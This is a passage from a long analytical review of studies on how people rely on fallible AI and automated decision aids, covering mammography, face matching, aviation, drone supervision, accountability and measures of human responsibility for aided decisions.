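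Any overall figure has this limit, because a student who knows that the aid errs on one sample in six still has to notice which one. In this task, it would have been more useful to tell students that the AI mislabels samples in which light cells only slightly outnumber dark ones. The percentage may have helped mainly by giving them a reason to keep looking at the cells. An image analyst could also keep looking for an aid's mistakes if they are visible, but not if the aid is a sensor whose data she cannot check.

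The main measure also counted only the samples on which the AI was wrong, so students could score well by rejecting all advice. They would have lost little by ignoring the AI because they could do this task well alone, but people doing a harder task would lose the benefit of its correct advice.

### Radiologists after ten correct suggestions

Experts might catch wrong advice without being told how accurate an aid is. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

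Radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% of mammograms correctly, and very experienced ones 45.5%.

The opening run gave them a reason to trust the aid, as the 50 perfect recommendations did in the artillery experiment. An aid that is right 70% of the time, as this one was on the later images, gets ten in a row right only about once in 35 attempts. Here too, the effect of the run is unknown because no group saw errors from the beginning.

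The fall from 80% to 20% may also overstate the harm because it is the difference between reading with right advice and reading with wrong advice, rather than between unaided reading and reading with wrong advice. The misuse figures from Fort Sill are based on the same kind of comparison.

According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical diagnosis, the evidence that reliance on AI harms doctors' performance comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. The evidence of benefit in breast screening is stronger. In a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per thousand. Both results can hold, because an aid that is seldom wrong can help overall even if doctors follow most of its mistakes. An experiment in which 30% of the advice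 is wrong shows how doctors respond to errors, but not how many errors a working system would cause.

### Warnings without a number

Designers who don't know an aid's accuracy, or don't want to publish it, can still warn users that it makes mistakes. In a second experiment with 198 people, Vicente and Matute replaced the percentage with a general message about possible errors and biases in AI. The message reduced people's tendency to adopt the AI's bias. In a third experiment, the message gave some protection, but people with AI support still made more errors than a group working without the AI.

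How strongly a warning is worded seems to matter. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, found that telling people about the benefits or drawbacks of a mammogram aid before they used it had no effect on overreliance. A stronger warning with fuller instructions reduced overreliance, and did so again when cancers were rarer. More general instruction does not always prevent the problem. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by wrong advice from a language model.

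*Interacting with fallible AI*, a 2025 study by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, went further. Some participants were told to question every piece of the AI's advice, while others received neutral instructions. According to TRR 318, the research center at Paderborn University that announced the study, participants sorted geometric shapes into categories or judged whether images were real or AI-generated. The quality of the advice declined during the experiment and later recovered.

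The call for skepticism hardly changed how people used the advice. It did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse. Participants noticed the growing number of errors without being urged to, and trusted the AI less as its advice got worse. Their trust did not return to its original level when the advice improved, so by the end of the experiment the greater danger may have been rejecting good advice.

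This result conflicts with the other warning experiments less than it seems to. The AI in Vicente and Matute's experiment made the same mistake every time, on samples that a careful student could classify alone, so a reminder to look again was enough to help. Looking again helps less when people can't tell a generated photograph from a real one. Doubt can then only make them reject more advice, whether it is right or wrong.

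A general warning also applies equally to good and bad aids, as the robot's admission of fallibility did in the drone experiment. Suppose a screener who is right 75% of the time switches to an aid's answer in half of their disagreements, and a warning cuts this to 30%. If the aid is right 60% of the time and its errors are independent of hers, the warning raises her accuracy from 67.5% to 70.5%. If the aid is right 90% of the time, the same warning lowers her accuracy from 82.5% to 79.5%. She can't tell whether the warning has helped or hurt her accuracy.

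If she were told the aid's accuracy and her own, she would know to keep her own answers when using the 60% aid and to follow the 90% aid.

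## Optional use: advice on request in face matching and automation switched on at will

Designers can let people decide when to use an aid instead of warning them about it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* suggests adding friction, such as an extra click, to slow users down at critical decisions and reduce their reliance on AI. Holbrook and colleagues likewise proposed showing advice only on request.

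An aid can be optional in three ways. A user may be free to choose whether to ask for advice. She may have to see the advice but be free to accept or reject it, as in most of the experiments so far. Or she may be free to hand the whole task to the machine, much as the Fort Sill students could when they chose whose answers would count for payment.

People who are free to reject advice may rarely do so. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, which rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials can confirm or change each rating, but they disagree with only 3.2%. Only about 18% of prisoners rated high-risk go on to reoffend, though the officials probably don't know this. The low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that officials rely too much on the system, because it also covers low-risk ratings,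 which may be right far more often.

### Advice at the press of a key

An officer at passport control has to decide whether a traveler is the person in the passport photograph, a task that psychologists call face matching. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments on this task with people living in Germany. Participants decided whether two gray photographs of men showed the same man, as they did in half of the pairs. A freely available face-recognition program gave the right answer for 92.5% of the pairs. Participants knew that the program could be wrong, but not how often.

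In the first experiment, 80 people judged 160 pairs each. For half of the pairs, the program's answer ("match" or "mismatch") appeared together with the faces. For the other half, participants had to press a key to see it, which they did 26.5% of the time. They got no feedback on their decisions.

Making advice optional had no measurable effect on overall accuracy. The published coefficients give the following estimates for a typical participant and a typical pair of faces.

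| | Right answers when the AI was right | Right answers when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown at once | 96% | 69% |
| Advice optional, participant asked | 97% | 62% |
| Advice optional, participant did not ask | 94% | 81% |

There were only two possible answers, so anyone who answered wrongly when the AI was wrong gave the AI's answer. Participants agreed with wrong advice an estimated 38% of the time after asking for it and 31% of the time when it appeared immediately. For right advice, the estimates were 97% and 96%, respectively. Only the difference for right advice was statistically reliable.

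The fairest comparison is between all pairs with optional advice and all pairs with automatic advice. Participants with optional advice were about one percentage point less accurate when the AI was right and six or seven points more accurate when it was wrong, though the second difference could be due to chance. The AI was wrong on only three pairs in 40, so overall accuracy was nearly the same.

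Participants may have asked for advice too rarely. If asking takes only a keypress, advice is worth seeing whenever it could change the answer. In a yes-or-no task where both errors are equally bad, it could do so whenever the user's confidence in her answer is lower than the aid's accuracy. Someone who thinks the aid is right 75% of the time has no reason to ask when she feels 85% sure, but she would ask if she knew it was right 92.5% of the time. Hiding the aid's accuracy can therefore lead to underreliance before the user has seen any advice.

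### Why people who ask also agree

Kokje and colleagues describe the high agreement with requested advice as overreliance, but they also think people asked because they were unsure. If so, agreeing more often may have been good judgment, since an unsure person should be more willing to accept advice.

Suppose a user is right on 95% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones, and the aid is right on 90% of both. By the disagreement formula, the aid is right in 86% of disagreements about hard pairs and 32% of disagreements about easy ones. When they disagree, the user should therefore usually change to the aid's answer on hard pairs and keep her own on easy ones. Suppose she changes her answer in 80% of disagreements about hard pairs and 20% of those about easy ones, whether or not she asked for the advice.

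Suppose the aid disagrees with the participant's first impression on 100 hard face pairs and 100 easy ones. She asks for advice on 80 of the hard pairs and 10 of the easy ones, and the experimenter shows her the advice on the rest anyway.

| | Switches after asking | Switches without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Hard pairs | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Easy pairs | 2 of 10 (20%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
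| All pairs | 66 of 90 (73%) | 34 of 110 (31%) |

Asking has no effect on her, but overall she switches more than twice as often after asking because she mostly asks about hard pairs. If she had switched on 95% of the hard pairs after asking and 80% without asking, the request itself would seem to matter, perhaps because people feel bound to use advice they asked for.

An experimenter could run this comparison by having participants rate their confidence and say whether they want advice, then showing the advice at random regardless of their answer. The face-matching experiment did not do this. Its statistical models account for each pair's general difficulty and each participant's skill, but not for a pair that one participant happened to find confusing.

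Without such a design, it is unclear what reliance means. Guo and colleagues assume in their definition that the person has consulted the aid before deciding, but most participants with optional advice had not. When they didn't ask for advice on a pair, they could agree with the AI without relying on it.

### Asking out of doubt

In the second experiment, 77 people saw the program's answer, "match" or "mismatch", for every pair of faces. The program also rated the similarity of the two faces as a percentage and classified any pair above 60% as a match. Participants saw this rating immediately for half of the pairs and could ask for it for the other half.

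Participants asked for 12.6% of the ratings, and asked more often when the advice was wrong (19.9%) than when it was right (12.0%). Overall accuracy again did not differ between the two arrangements. But participants agreed with the program's advice less after asking for a rating than when the rating appeared automatically.

Kokje and colleagues conclude that optional ratings reduced overreliance. The selection problem applies here too, in the opposite direction, because people probably asked for a rating when they already distrusted the advice. Their distrust was only slightly informative, since the advice was still correct about 88% of the time when they asked, compared with 92.5% overall. After asking, they rejected more correct advice, which lowered their accuracy, and they did not do reliably better when the advice was wrong. These results look more like underreliance than reduced overreliance.

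In a companion study, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), the program's errors tended to have ratings close to the cutoff. A "match" with a rating of 62% therefore deserved more doubt than one with a rating of 95%. Participants in the optional-rating experiment knew where the cutoff was, but they might have used the ratings better if they had also known that errors were more common near it.

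### Advice only when the two disagree

In the third experiment, users no longer chose whether to see advice. Eighty-six people judged 40 pairs without help and 40 with advice shown immediately. For the other 40, they answered first, saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs, and could then change their own.

Participants switched in 43.6% of these disagreements. They switched 59% of the time when the AI was right and 16% when it was wrong, which corresponds to a d' of about 1.2 for telling right advice from wrong. The drone operators in Experiment 1 had a d' of only about 0.5.

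The published percentages imply these counts for the two arrangements with advice:

| | Advice shown at once | Advice only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answers when the AI was right (3,182 decisions) | 192 | 138 |
| Wrong final answers when the AI was wrong (258 decisions) | 73 | 97 |
| Right final answers overall | 92.3% | 93.2% |

The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically reliable, but the differences in the first two rows were. With advice only on disagreement, participants made fewer errors when the AI was right and more when it was wrong, so they ended up agreeing with the AI more often in both cases.

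Kokje and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that showing advice only when the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer made people follow the AI less. They count only the cases in which participants saw advice, which under this arrangement were all disagreements. When the advice appeared immediately, they also count the many pairs on which participants would have agreed with the AI anyway. They acknowledge that agreement was higher under the disagreement-only arrangement once they include the pairs on which the first answer matched the AI's.

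The same problem affects their explanation for the 97 errors. In 66 of them, the participant's first answer was wrong in the same way as the AI's, so no advice appeared. When the authors leave these cases out, the disagreement-only arrangement looks better than showing advice at once. But people who saw the advice at once presumably made many of the same errors for the same reason, and those errors stay in their count. The exclusion therefore removes the most difficult cases from only one side of the comparison.

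The 66 cases also suggest that wrong advice did little harm when it was shown immediately. On pairs that the AI got wrong, participants erred 26% of the time before seeing any advice and 28% of the time when the wrong advice appeared with the faces.

Showing only disagreements can also mislead users about the aid's accuracy. The AI was right on 92.5% of all pairs but on only 64% of those where it contradicted the participant. A user who judged it by the advice she saw would greatly underrate it, even if she later learned every correct answer. Participants were less confident when they rightly accepted advice than when they rightly rejected it, but the experiment did not measure how accurate they thought the AI was.

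### The team against the AI alone

A passport office could also let the program decide alone. In the disagreement-only arrangement, participants averaged 93.2% accuracy, slightly above the AI's 92.5%, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance. This was the first group average in the three experiments to exceed the AI's accuracy.

In the companion study, no group did. In its first experiment, 94 people judged four sets of 48 pairs, one without an aid and three with the same program, which was about 93% accurate. The experimenters described the program as 95% accurate for one set, 70% accurate for another, and of unknown accuracy for the third. Scores were highest when the accuracy was described as unknown, but they did not differ reliably among the three aided sets. Since both stated figures were false, the experiment provides little evidence about the value of disclosing a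 true one.

Forty of the 94 participants scored higher than the AI when its accuracy was unknown, 31 when they thought it was 70% accurate, and 30 when they thought it was 95% accurate. But 30 participants also beat it with no aid, so most of these successes need not have come from using its advice well. Luck also matters with only 48 pairs. Someone whose true accuracy was 92%, slightly below the AI's, would still outscore it nearly half the time.

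### Aviators who could switch the automation on

A user who hands over a task gives up more control than one who asks for advice, because the machine acts without her approving each decision. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) studied this kind of handover at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*. Seventeen Army aviators, who had flown about 2,200 hours on average, used a simulator to track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and handle communications all at once.

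Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes. Automation was available for every task, with a reliability of 70% in two trials and 90% in the other two. The aviators could switch it on themselves, which the researchers call delegation, or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance fell below a threshold, called compliance. "Reliance" means the time the automation was on. The researchers do not report whether the aviators knew how reliable the automation was.

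Participants used the 70% automation about as much as the 90% automation. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both seemed good enough to them, and that may well have been true. Someone doing four tasks at once may do worse on one of them than even the 70% automation would. If so, using the two about equally was not a failure to calibrate.

The difference between the two levels may also have been hard to see. The experimenters created them by changing how quickly the automation responded and how closely it kept a task within bounds. At the lower level, aviators would have seen slower or looser control rather than plainly wrong answers, and they had only a few minutes to notice it. With 17 participants, the study could also have missed a modest difference in use.

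The type of task had a much larger effect. Aviators chose to switch on the automation in 87% of trials for resource management and 75% for tracking, but in only 37% for communications and 35% for system monitoring. Resource management and tracking need constant adjustment, so automating them frees the most attention. The aviators' general trust in automation, rated beforehand, predicted how much they trusted this system, but neither predicted how much they used it.

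Aviators followed prompts more often when their workload was high. Their average workload rating was 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. Following prompts more often under high workload resembles asking for advice when unsure, and can be just as sensible.

Task scores were about one point higher for each additional 10% of the time that the aviators had the automation on. Workload ratings did not change, perhaps because the aviators kept watching the automation after switching it on. The gain in scores is only a correlation, since the aviators chose when to use the automation. The true benefit was larger than one point if they mostly used it when they were struggling, and smaller if the more skillful aviators used it more.

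Aviators used automation for longer when they delegated a task to it than when they complied with a prompt. Ranes and colleagues take this as a sign that people stay with automation longer when they feel in control. Timing is a simpler explanation, because an aviator could delegate a task in the first second, but a prompt came only after performance had dropped, which left less of a five-minute trial for the automation to run. The study also had no group with compulsory automation, so it cannot show whether letting aviators choose works better than deciding for them.

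### Does answering first protect people?

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) provides the strongest support for making AI input optional. The final analysis covered 199 people who picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photographs of meals and chose a replacement. A simulated AI named the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw them only after clicking a button, giving an initial answer or waiting 30 seconds.

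When the AI named the wrong ingredient, people who had to click, answer or wait before seeing its suggestion followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw it at once. The first group also picked the right ingredient more often, in 27% of cases compared with 8%, but people with no AI picked it in 49% of cases on the same questions.

Over all questions, however, the two groups picked the right ingredient about equally often (57% and 56%). Since the AI was right on three quarters of the questions, the extra step must have lowered accuracy with right advice from about 72% to 67%. A gain of 19 points under wrong advice and a loss of five under right advice cancel out when the aid is right about 80% of the time, so the extra step helps only if the aid is less accurate than that. If people reacted similarly in face matching, the extra step would do harm with an aid that is 92.5%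 accurate.

The published results combine the three designs, so the experiment provides less evidence about advice on request than its conclusions imply. The designs did not differ reliably, but any one could have been somewhat better or worse than the others. The benefit when the advice was wrong was also clearer among people who enjoy demanding thinking.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested the first-answer requirement alone. Trainee teachers read descriptions of classroom problems and chose a plan and a reason for it. One group answered before seeing an AI recommendation, and another saw the recommendation first. Both groups could then revise their answers.

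Half of the 12 recommendations were misleading. On those, trainees who had answered first had 1.9 times the other group's odds of a fully correct final answer, and they copied the whole recommendation less often. On the good recommendations, their odds of a correct answer were 0.82 times the other group's. That difference was not statistically reliable, but the margin of error runs from 0.60 to 1.13, so answering first could still have lowered their odds substantially. Yan therefore does not claim that answering first is harmless when the advice is good.

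Agudo and colleagues also found that wrong AI advice did more damage when people saw it before making their own judgment. Their participants judged the guilt of defendants from witness statements, with advice from an AI that was wrong in one case out of three. The researchers didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was because officials who use such systems usually don't know either.

Earlier evidence gave less support to the idea that a first answer protects people. The drone operators gave a first answer but abandoned it in most cases where the machine disagreed, and the timing of advice made little difference in the knife-search and deepfake experiments. Perhaps a first answer protects people only if they have good reasons for it. The trainee teachers could compare the AI's recommendation with the description of the classroom, while the drone operators had only an uncertain memory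 of a symbol.

Kokje and colleagues suggest that delaying advice may be useful at passport control because the stakes are high and skepticism is better than automation bias. But they also say that rejecting correct advice is the greater concern when an algorithm is far more accurate than people, as face-matching algorithms tend to be. That concern weighs against delaying advice at passport control.

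When advice is available only on request, an officer who feels sure that an impostor is the person in the photograph has no reason to ask for it, so she never learns that the program would have classed the pair as a mismatch. Showing her the advice whenever it differs from her answer would give her that warning. In the experiment, participants changed a wrong first answer in 59% of the cases where the AI's answer was correct. However, half of those pairs were mismatches, and impostors are rare at a real border, so the rate there may differ.

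## Responsibility for the final decision

A passport officer usually has the final say, whether she sees a program's advice on every traveler or only on request. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) reports that governments answer worries about autonomous weapons with a similar assurance that a human will stay in the loop. Relying on human control in this way assumes that a person who is responsible for a decision will use the machine's advice sensibly.

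A screener can be responsible for a decision in several senses. A supervisor may tell her that the decision is hers, as the robot told the drone operators. The screener may expect to explain her decisions afterward, which psychologists call *accountability*. She may earn a bonus or a reprimand depending on the outcome. Her decisions also may or may not affect what happens. Douer and Meyer call an assigned duty *role responsibility* and a person's actual influence on the outcome *causal responsibility*. An officer who signs whatever the machine recommends has role responsibility but almost no causal responsibility.

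In the experiments described so far, paying people for accuracy made them seek AI advice less and answer more accurately, but awarding points did not measurably help Bartlett and McCarley's participants.

### When effort seems dispensable

In 1996, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka suggested that people may rely too much on machines because of *diffusion of responsibility*. People in a group often work less hard than they would alone, since each feels less responsible for the result. A person working with a machine might make less effort for the same reason.

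Dzindolet and colleagues included this idea in their account for the US Army. They borrowed a theory from the psychologist Shepperd, in which people's effort depends on whether they think the group needs their contribution, whether they will benefit if the group succeeds, and whether the benefit is worth the effort. In a 1982 experiment on the first point, people listed uses for an object either alone or in groups of nine. Those in groups made less effort when the object was a knife, but not when it was a detached doorknob, which is harder to find uses for. In a 1998 experiment on the second point, people produced less when their chance of a reward was 1 in 200 than when it was 7 in 10.

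Neither experiment involved a machine. The Army report's evidence about machines includes the 1993 flight simulation described earlier, in which people relied too much on an automated system while doing two other tasks by hand, but not when monitoring the system was their only task. Dzindolet and colleagues take this as a sign that people put less effort into monitoring when it takes effort away from other tasks. The result is weaker evidence for diffusion of responsibility, because someone who felt less responsible might have made less effort with only one task too.

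A person who feels dispensable may also be right. As calculated earlier, a screener who is right 75% of the time can add only about one percentage point to the accuracy of a 90% aid that answers yes or no. With a 60% aid, nearly all of the team's accuracy depends on her. If she doesn't know how accurate her aid is, she can't tell how much her effort matters. If she also expects machines to be nearly perfect, she may make less effort with the 60% aid, when the team needs her most.

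Dzindolet and colleagues did not expect anonymity to make the problem worse, because when a person works with a computer, someone can usually identify the person's contribution and evaluates it. That is true in a laboratory, where the computer records every answer. But at a checkpoint, nobody can evaluate a screener's failure to find a weapon if the weapon is never found. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that military decision aids may weaken their users' sense of responsibility and so erode accountability.

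### Holding students and pilots to account

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the kind of error that accountability was supposed to prevent. Eighty students did a simulated flying task. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when they passed points on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told them the aid was not completely reliable but that the gauges and other instruments were always right.

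Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a recommendation that contradicted the instruments on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed, on average, 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations. One student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

The students followed the aid over instruments they knew to be right, and overrating the aid can hardly explain this. It announced 94% of events, but they estimated afterward that it had announced about 81%.

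The aid nevertheless helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. They got about 11 more right among the 88 events where the aid worked, and about six fewer among the other 12. They could have kept the gain and avoided most of the loss by glancing at the instruments before following a recommendation.

Accountability might make people check the machine's advice. Wilkins's thesis on accountability and automation cites earlier research in which accountability reduced certain biases and led people to think in more complex ways. In an experiment on automation bias that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000, students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. The effect probably depends on what people are accountable for,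 since someone accountable for speed would have a reason to check less.

The results for professional pilots were less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

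This second result is only a correlation. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, in which case making a careless pilot accountable would not make him careful. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also reports the benefit for people who "perceived themselves as accountable". Pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's instructions may have added little to their sense of accountability.

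Accountability also made people share more resources with an AI system in a study of 40 people by León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021), *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, but sharing resources with a machine is a different skill from judging its advice.

These were mostly monitoring tasks, and the flying students had instruments that were always right, which people looking for threats usually lack. A glance at the instruments gave the students the correct answer, however accurate the aid was. A screener who checks an alarm has only an ambiguous image. If she is right 75% of the time on her own and the aid is right 90% of the time, her accuracy falls by 15 percentage points when accountability makes her trust her own judgment over the aid's. The flight task could not reveal such underreliance, because people who checked the instruments and acted on them were always right.

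Findings about errors of omission probably carry over better to threat detection. Some weapons that software fails to flag are easy to see, and a screener who expects to be held responsible for missing them has a reason to keep looking at unflagged bags. But if she is held responsible for missed weapons and never for needless searches, she may search more bags. That would change her criterion for searching without improving her ability to tell a knife from an umbrella.

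### Measuring a person's share in the decision

Douer and Meyer's measure of causal responsibility shows how much of a person's decision an observer could not have predicted from the aid's answer. It uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If X can take several values with probabilities p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. For a yes-or-no decision with an aid, the measure is

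responsibility = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

X is the person's final decision and Y is the aid's answer. H(X) and H(Y) are the uncertainty about each, and H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about the two together. Subtracting H(Y) from H(X,Y) gives the uncertainty about the decision that remains once the aid's answer is known. Dividing the result by H(X) gives a share between 0 and 1.

Suppose an aid and two people who use it each answer "threat" on half of the images. One person goes against the aid on 5% of images, and the other, who adds more information of her own, does so on 30%.

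| | Nearly always follows the aid | Adds her own information |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer "threat" | 47.5% | 35% |
| Aid "threat", person "safe" | 2.5% | 15% |
| Aid "safe", person "threat" | 2.5% | 15% |
| Both answer "safe" | 47.5% | 35% |
| H(X,Y) | 1.29 bits | 1.88 bits |
| H(Y) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| H(X) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Responsibility | 29% | 88% |

A person's share of responsibility is zero if they always do what the aid recommends. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) mention an operator in an isolated room who authorizes a weapon to fire every time a light goes on. He complies with a rule that a human must approve each shot, but he has no information besides the light, so his approval adds nothing to the decision.

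The share is best read as the person's *unique* contribution, as Douer and Meyer call it, and not as a measure of good judgment. Someone who decided by tossing a coin would score 100%, because the aid's answers would not help predict theirs. A person can also score low without deferring to the aid. The right-hand column would be exactly the same for the screener in the first section who never saw the aid's advice but agreed with it on 70% of images. She scores only 88%, although she makes every decision alone.

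The measure is also an average over many decisions, so it can't show who was responsible for a particular accident. For single events, Douer and Meyer describe an older model in which a person's responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation, mainly in what others did, that would have made the person's action decisive. If a screener has the final say and lets a bomb through, her action is already decisive, so N is 0 and her responsibility is 1. Under this model she is fully responsible for that bomb, even if her average share of responsibility across the checkpoint's decisions is tiny.

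### Poor judges with a good aid

Douer and Meyer tested their measure in 2019 with 60 students at Tel Aviv University, who played quality inspectors in a factory. Students saw a rectangle on a screen and had to decide whether it was a defective item, which tended to be longer, or an intact one, which tended to be shorter. A red or green square showed the aid's answer. The experimenters varied how much the lengths of the two groups overlapped, so that students without an aid had a d' of either 1 or 2.3 (about 69% or 87% accuracy). Each student worked with two aids, one with a d' of 1 and one with a d' of 2.3.

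The students read that the aids might differ in accuracy, but the paper doesn't mention any accuracy figures in their instructions. They had 50 practice items with each aid before the 50 that counted, and learned after every item whether they had been right. The theoretical share in the table is for an ideal user who knows the aid's characteristics. The last column averages three ratings, each from 1 to 7, of the student's own contribution.

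| Student's d' | Aid's d' | Theoretical share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The measured share was far from the ideal only when poor judges had a good aid. Estimates from the published criteria suggest that these students overruled the aid on about ten items in 100, while an ideal user in their position would have done so on about two. Their d' with the aid was 2.0, below the aid's 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the colored square.

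Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated their ability relative to the aid's. Yet the students with poor eyesight for the task rated their own ability at 4.5 out of 7, while students in general rated the good aid's at 5.4. They seem to have known that the aid was better, but not by how much or how to act on it. Their criterion shifted about half as far as it should have. The shift was similar for Bartlett and McCarley's participants, who knew their aid's accuracy, so hiding the aid's accuracy probably explains only part of the shortfall.

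Students' ratings of their own contribution rose and fell with their measured share, but statistically the ratings depended more on how good the students thought the aid was than on that share. If that is generally true, an impressive description of an aid could make its users feel less responsible without changing what they do.

The students also rated how far a human using each aid "remains responsible" for the process. The poor judges gave an average of 4.3 for the good aid, although they rated their own contribution at only 2.5. Douer and Meyer standardized the scores, found that the two kinds of rating followed the same pattern, and concluded that people judge others as they judge themselves. The raw scores could also mean that people hold a user responsible for more than she contributes, but the two numbers are not strictly comparable because the questions were worded differently.

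In a second experiment, 30 poor judges used two aids that were equally good at telling defective items from intact ones. One was set to miss almost no defective items. It marked 80% of items red, and only 51% of those were defective, but 99% of the items it marked green were intact. The theoretical share of responsibility rose from 12% with the ordinary setting to 73% with this one, and the measured share rose from 43% to 85%.

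Engineers often set mine detectors the same way. The operator then learns little from an alarm and has to judge most of the marked objects herself. Her causal responsibility grows because of a setting that somebody else chose and may not have told her about.

The students responded almost ideally to the frequent red signals but relied too little on the green ones. At their average criterion, they would have rejected about one in seven intact items marked green, while an ideal user would have accepted nearly all of them. They also rated this aid's ability at 3.6 out of 7 and the other aid's at 5.9, though the two differed only in threshold.

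### Advice, consent and veto

Designers can also change how much a user has to do to exercise the final say. In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022), 41 people each supervised four simulated drones on four five-minute missions. The drones photographed possible targets, each of which had to be labeled "friendly", "enemy" or "neutral". The experimenters told participants that the drones were about 90% reliable at finding and labeling targets, which was close to the true figure of about 92% for each task.

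In the manual condition, the drones only took the photographs. In the advice condition, a message suggested a label, and the participant chose one from a menu. In the consent condition, the drone had already selected a label, which the participant confirmed or changed. In the veto condition, the drone's label stood unless the participant changed it.

| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
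| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload rating | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Participants who chose a wrong convoy route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Participants had the same information and authority under advice and consent. The only difference was that they had to select a label under advice and confirm a preselected one under consent. Yet accuracy was four points higher with consent, and workload and stress were significantly lower. The most likely reason is time pressure. Participants had about two dozen photographs to process in five minutes while watching four cameras, and a preselected label that is usually right saves a step each time.

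That convenience had a drawback under veto, where participants corrected the fewest wrong labels. The article is inconsistent about the other two conditions. Its results section reports that failures to correct labels increased with the drones' authority, which would make advice the best condition, but its discussion describes consent as the best.

If the accuracy score covers all 26 targets on a mission, including the two the drones missed, a participant under veto who did nothing would have scored about 85%. The average was 88.5%, which would mean that people corrected about one of the drones' four errors. Rebensky and colleagues also argue from the route choices that the middle levels of authority keep people better informed, but participants made so few wrong choices that the differences could easily be due to chance.

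Douer and Meyer's model treats consent and veto alike because its ideal user overrules the machine whenever she should, whether by acting or by refusing to act. Real users are evidently less willing to undo a finished decision than to withhold approval. One participant complained of "not having any control and just reviewing", although participants could change any label under veto. No group had to justify its labels to anyone, so the study shows the effect of dividing authority but not the effect of accountability.

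### Blame without control

If an organization makes a person responsible for the final decision without telling her how accurate the aid is, it can blame her for errors she had no good way to prevent. Douer and Meyer cite the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who carry the moral and legal responsibility when the system fails.

Blame is especially likely to be unfair when investigators look only at cases that went wrong. As calculated earlier, an ideal user who is right 80% of the time without help still errs in 68% of the cases where a detector with 90% accuracy is wrong. Investigators reviewing those cases would usually find that she had followed bad advice, even though nobody with her abilities could have done better overall.

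Some ways of following bad advice are more blameworthy than others. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026), an article on the ethics of such errors, distinguishes weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without consulting readily accessible evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, she follows it despite knowing of that evidence. The article associates the weak form with negligence. That would describe a flying student who never glanced at the gauges, but not the drone operators, who had nothing left to consult because the symbol was gone from the photograph.

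The aid's accuracy matters a great deal for the strong form. It is a mistake to follow a machine against an instrument that is always right, but it is usually sensible to follow an aid that is 90% accurate against one's own doubtful impression of an X-ray image. A user who doesn't know the aid's accuracy can't tell how much weight to give her own impression.

Telling her how accurate the aid is would not necessarily give her more influence. In Douer and Meyer's experiment, an ideal user who knew all about the good aid would have had a 12% share in the decisions, while the students had 46% and did worse. Knowing the accuracy lets people use their influence well, which means rarely if the aid is much better than they are. Blaming them for following such an aid would then be unfair for a different reason, because following it was the right policy. Douer and Meyer also warn that operators who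 feel they make no difference may interfere more than they should, or lose the motivation to act when they must.

The best counterargument is that accountability at least makes people check. The student experiments support this, but the attempt to make professional pilots more accountable does not. Checking also helps only if it can reveal the error, as it could with a gauge but often can't with a blurred image.

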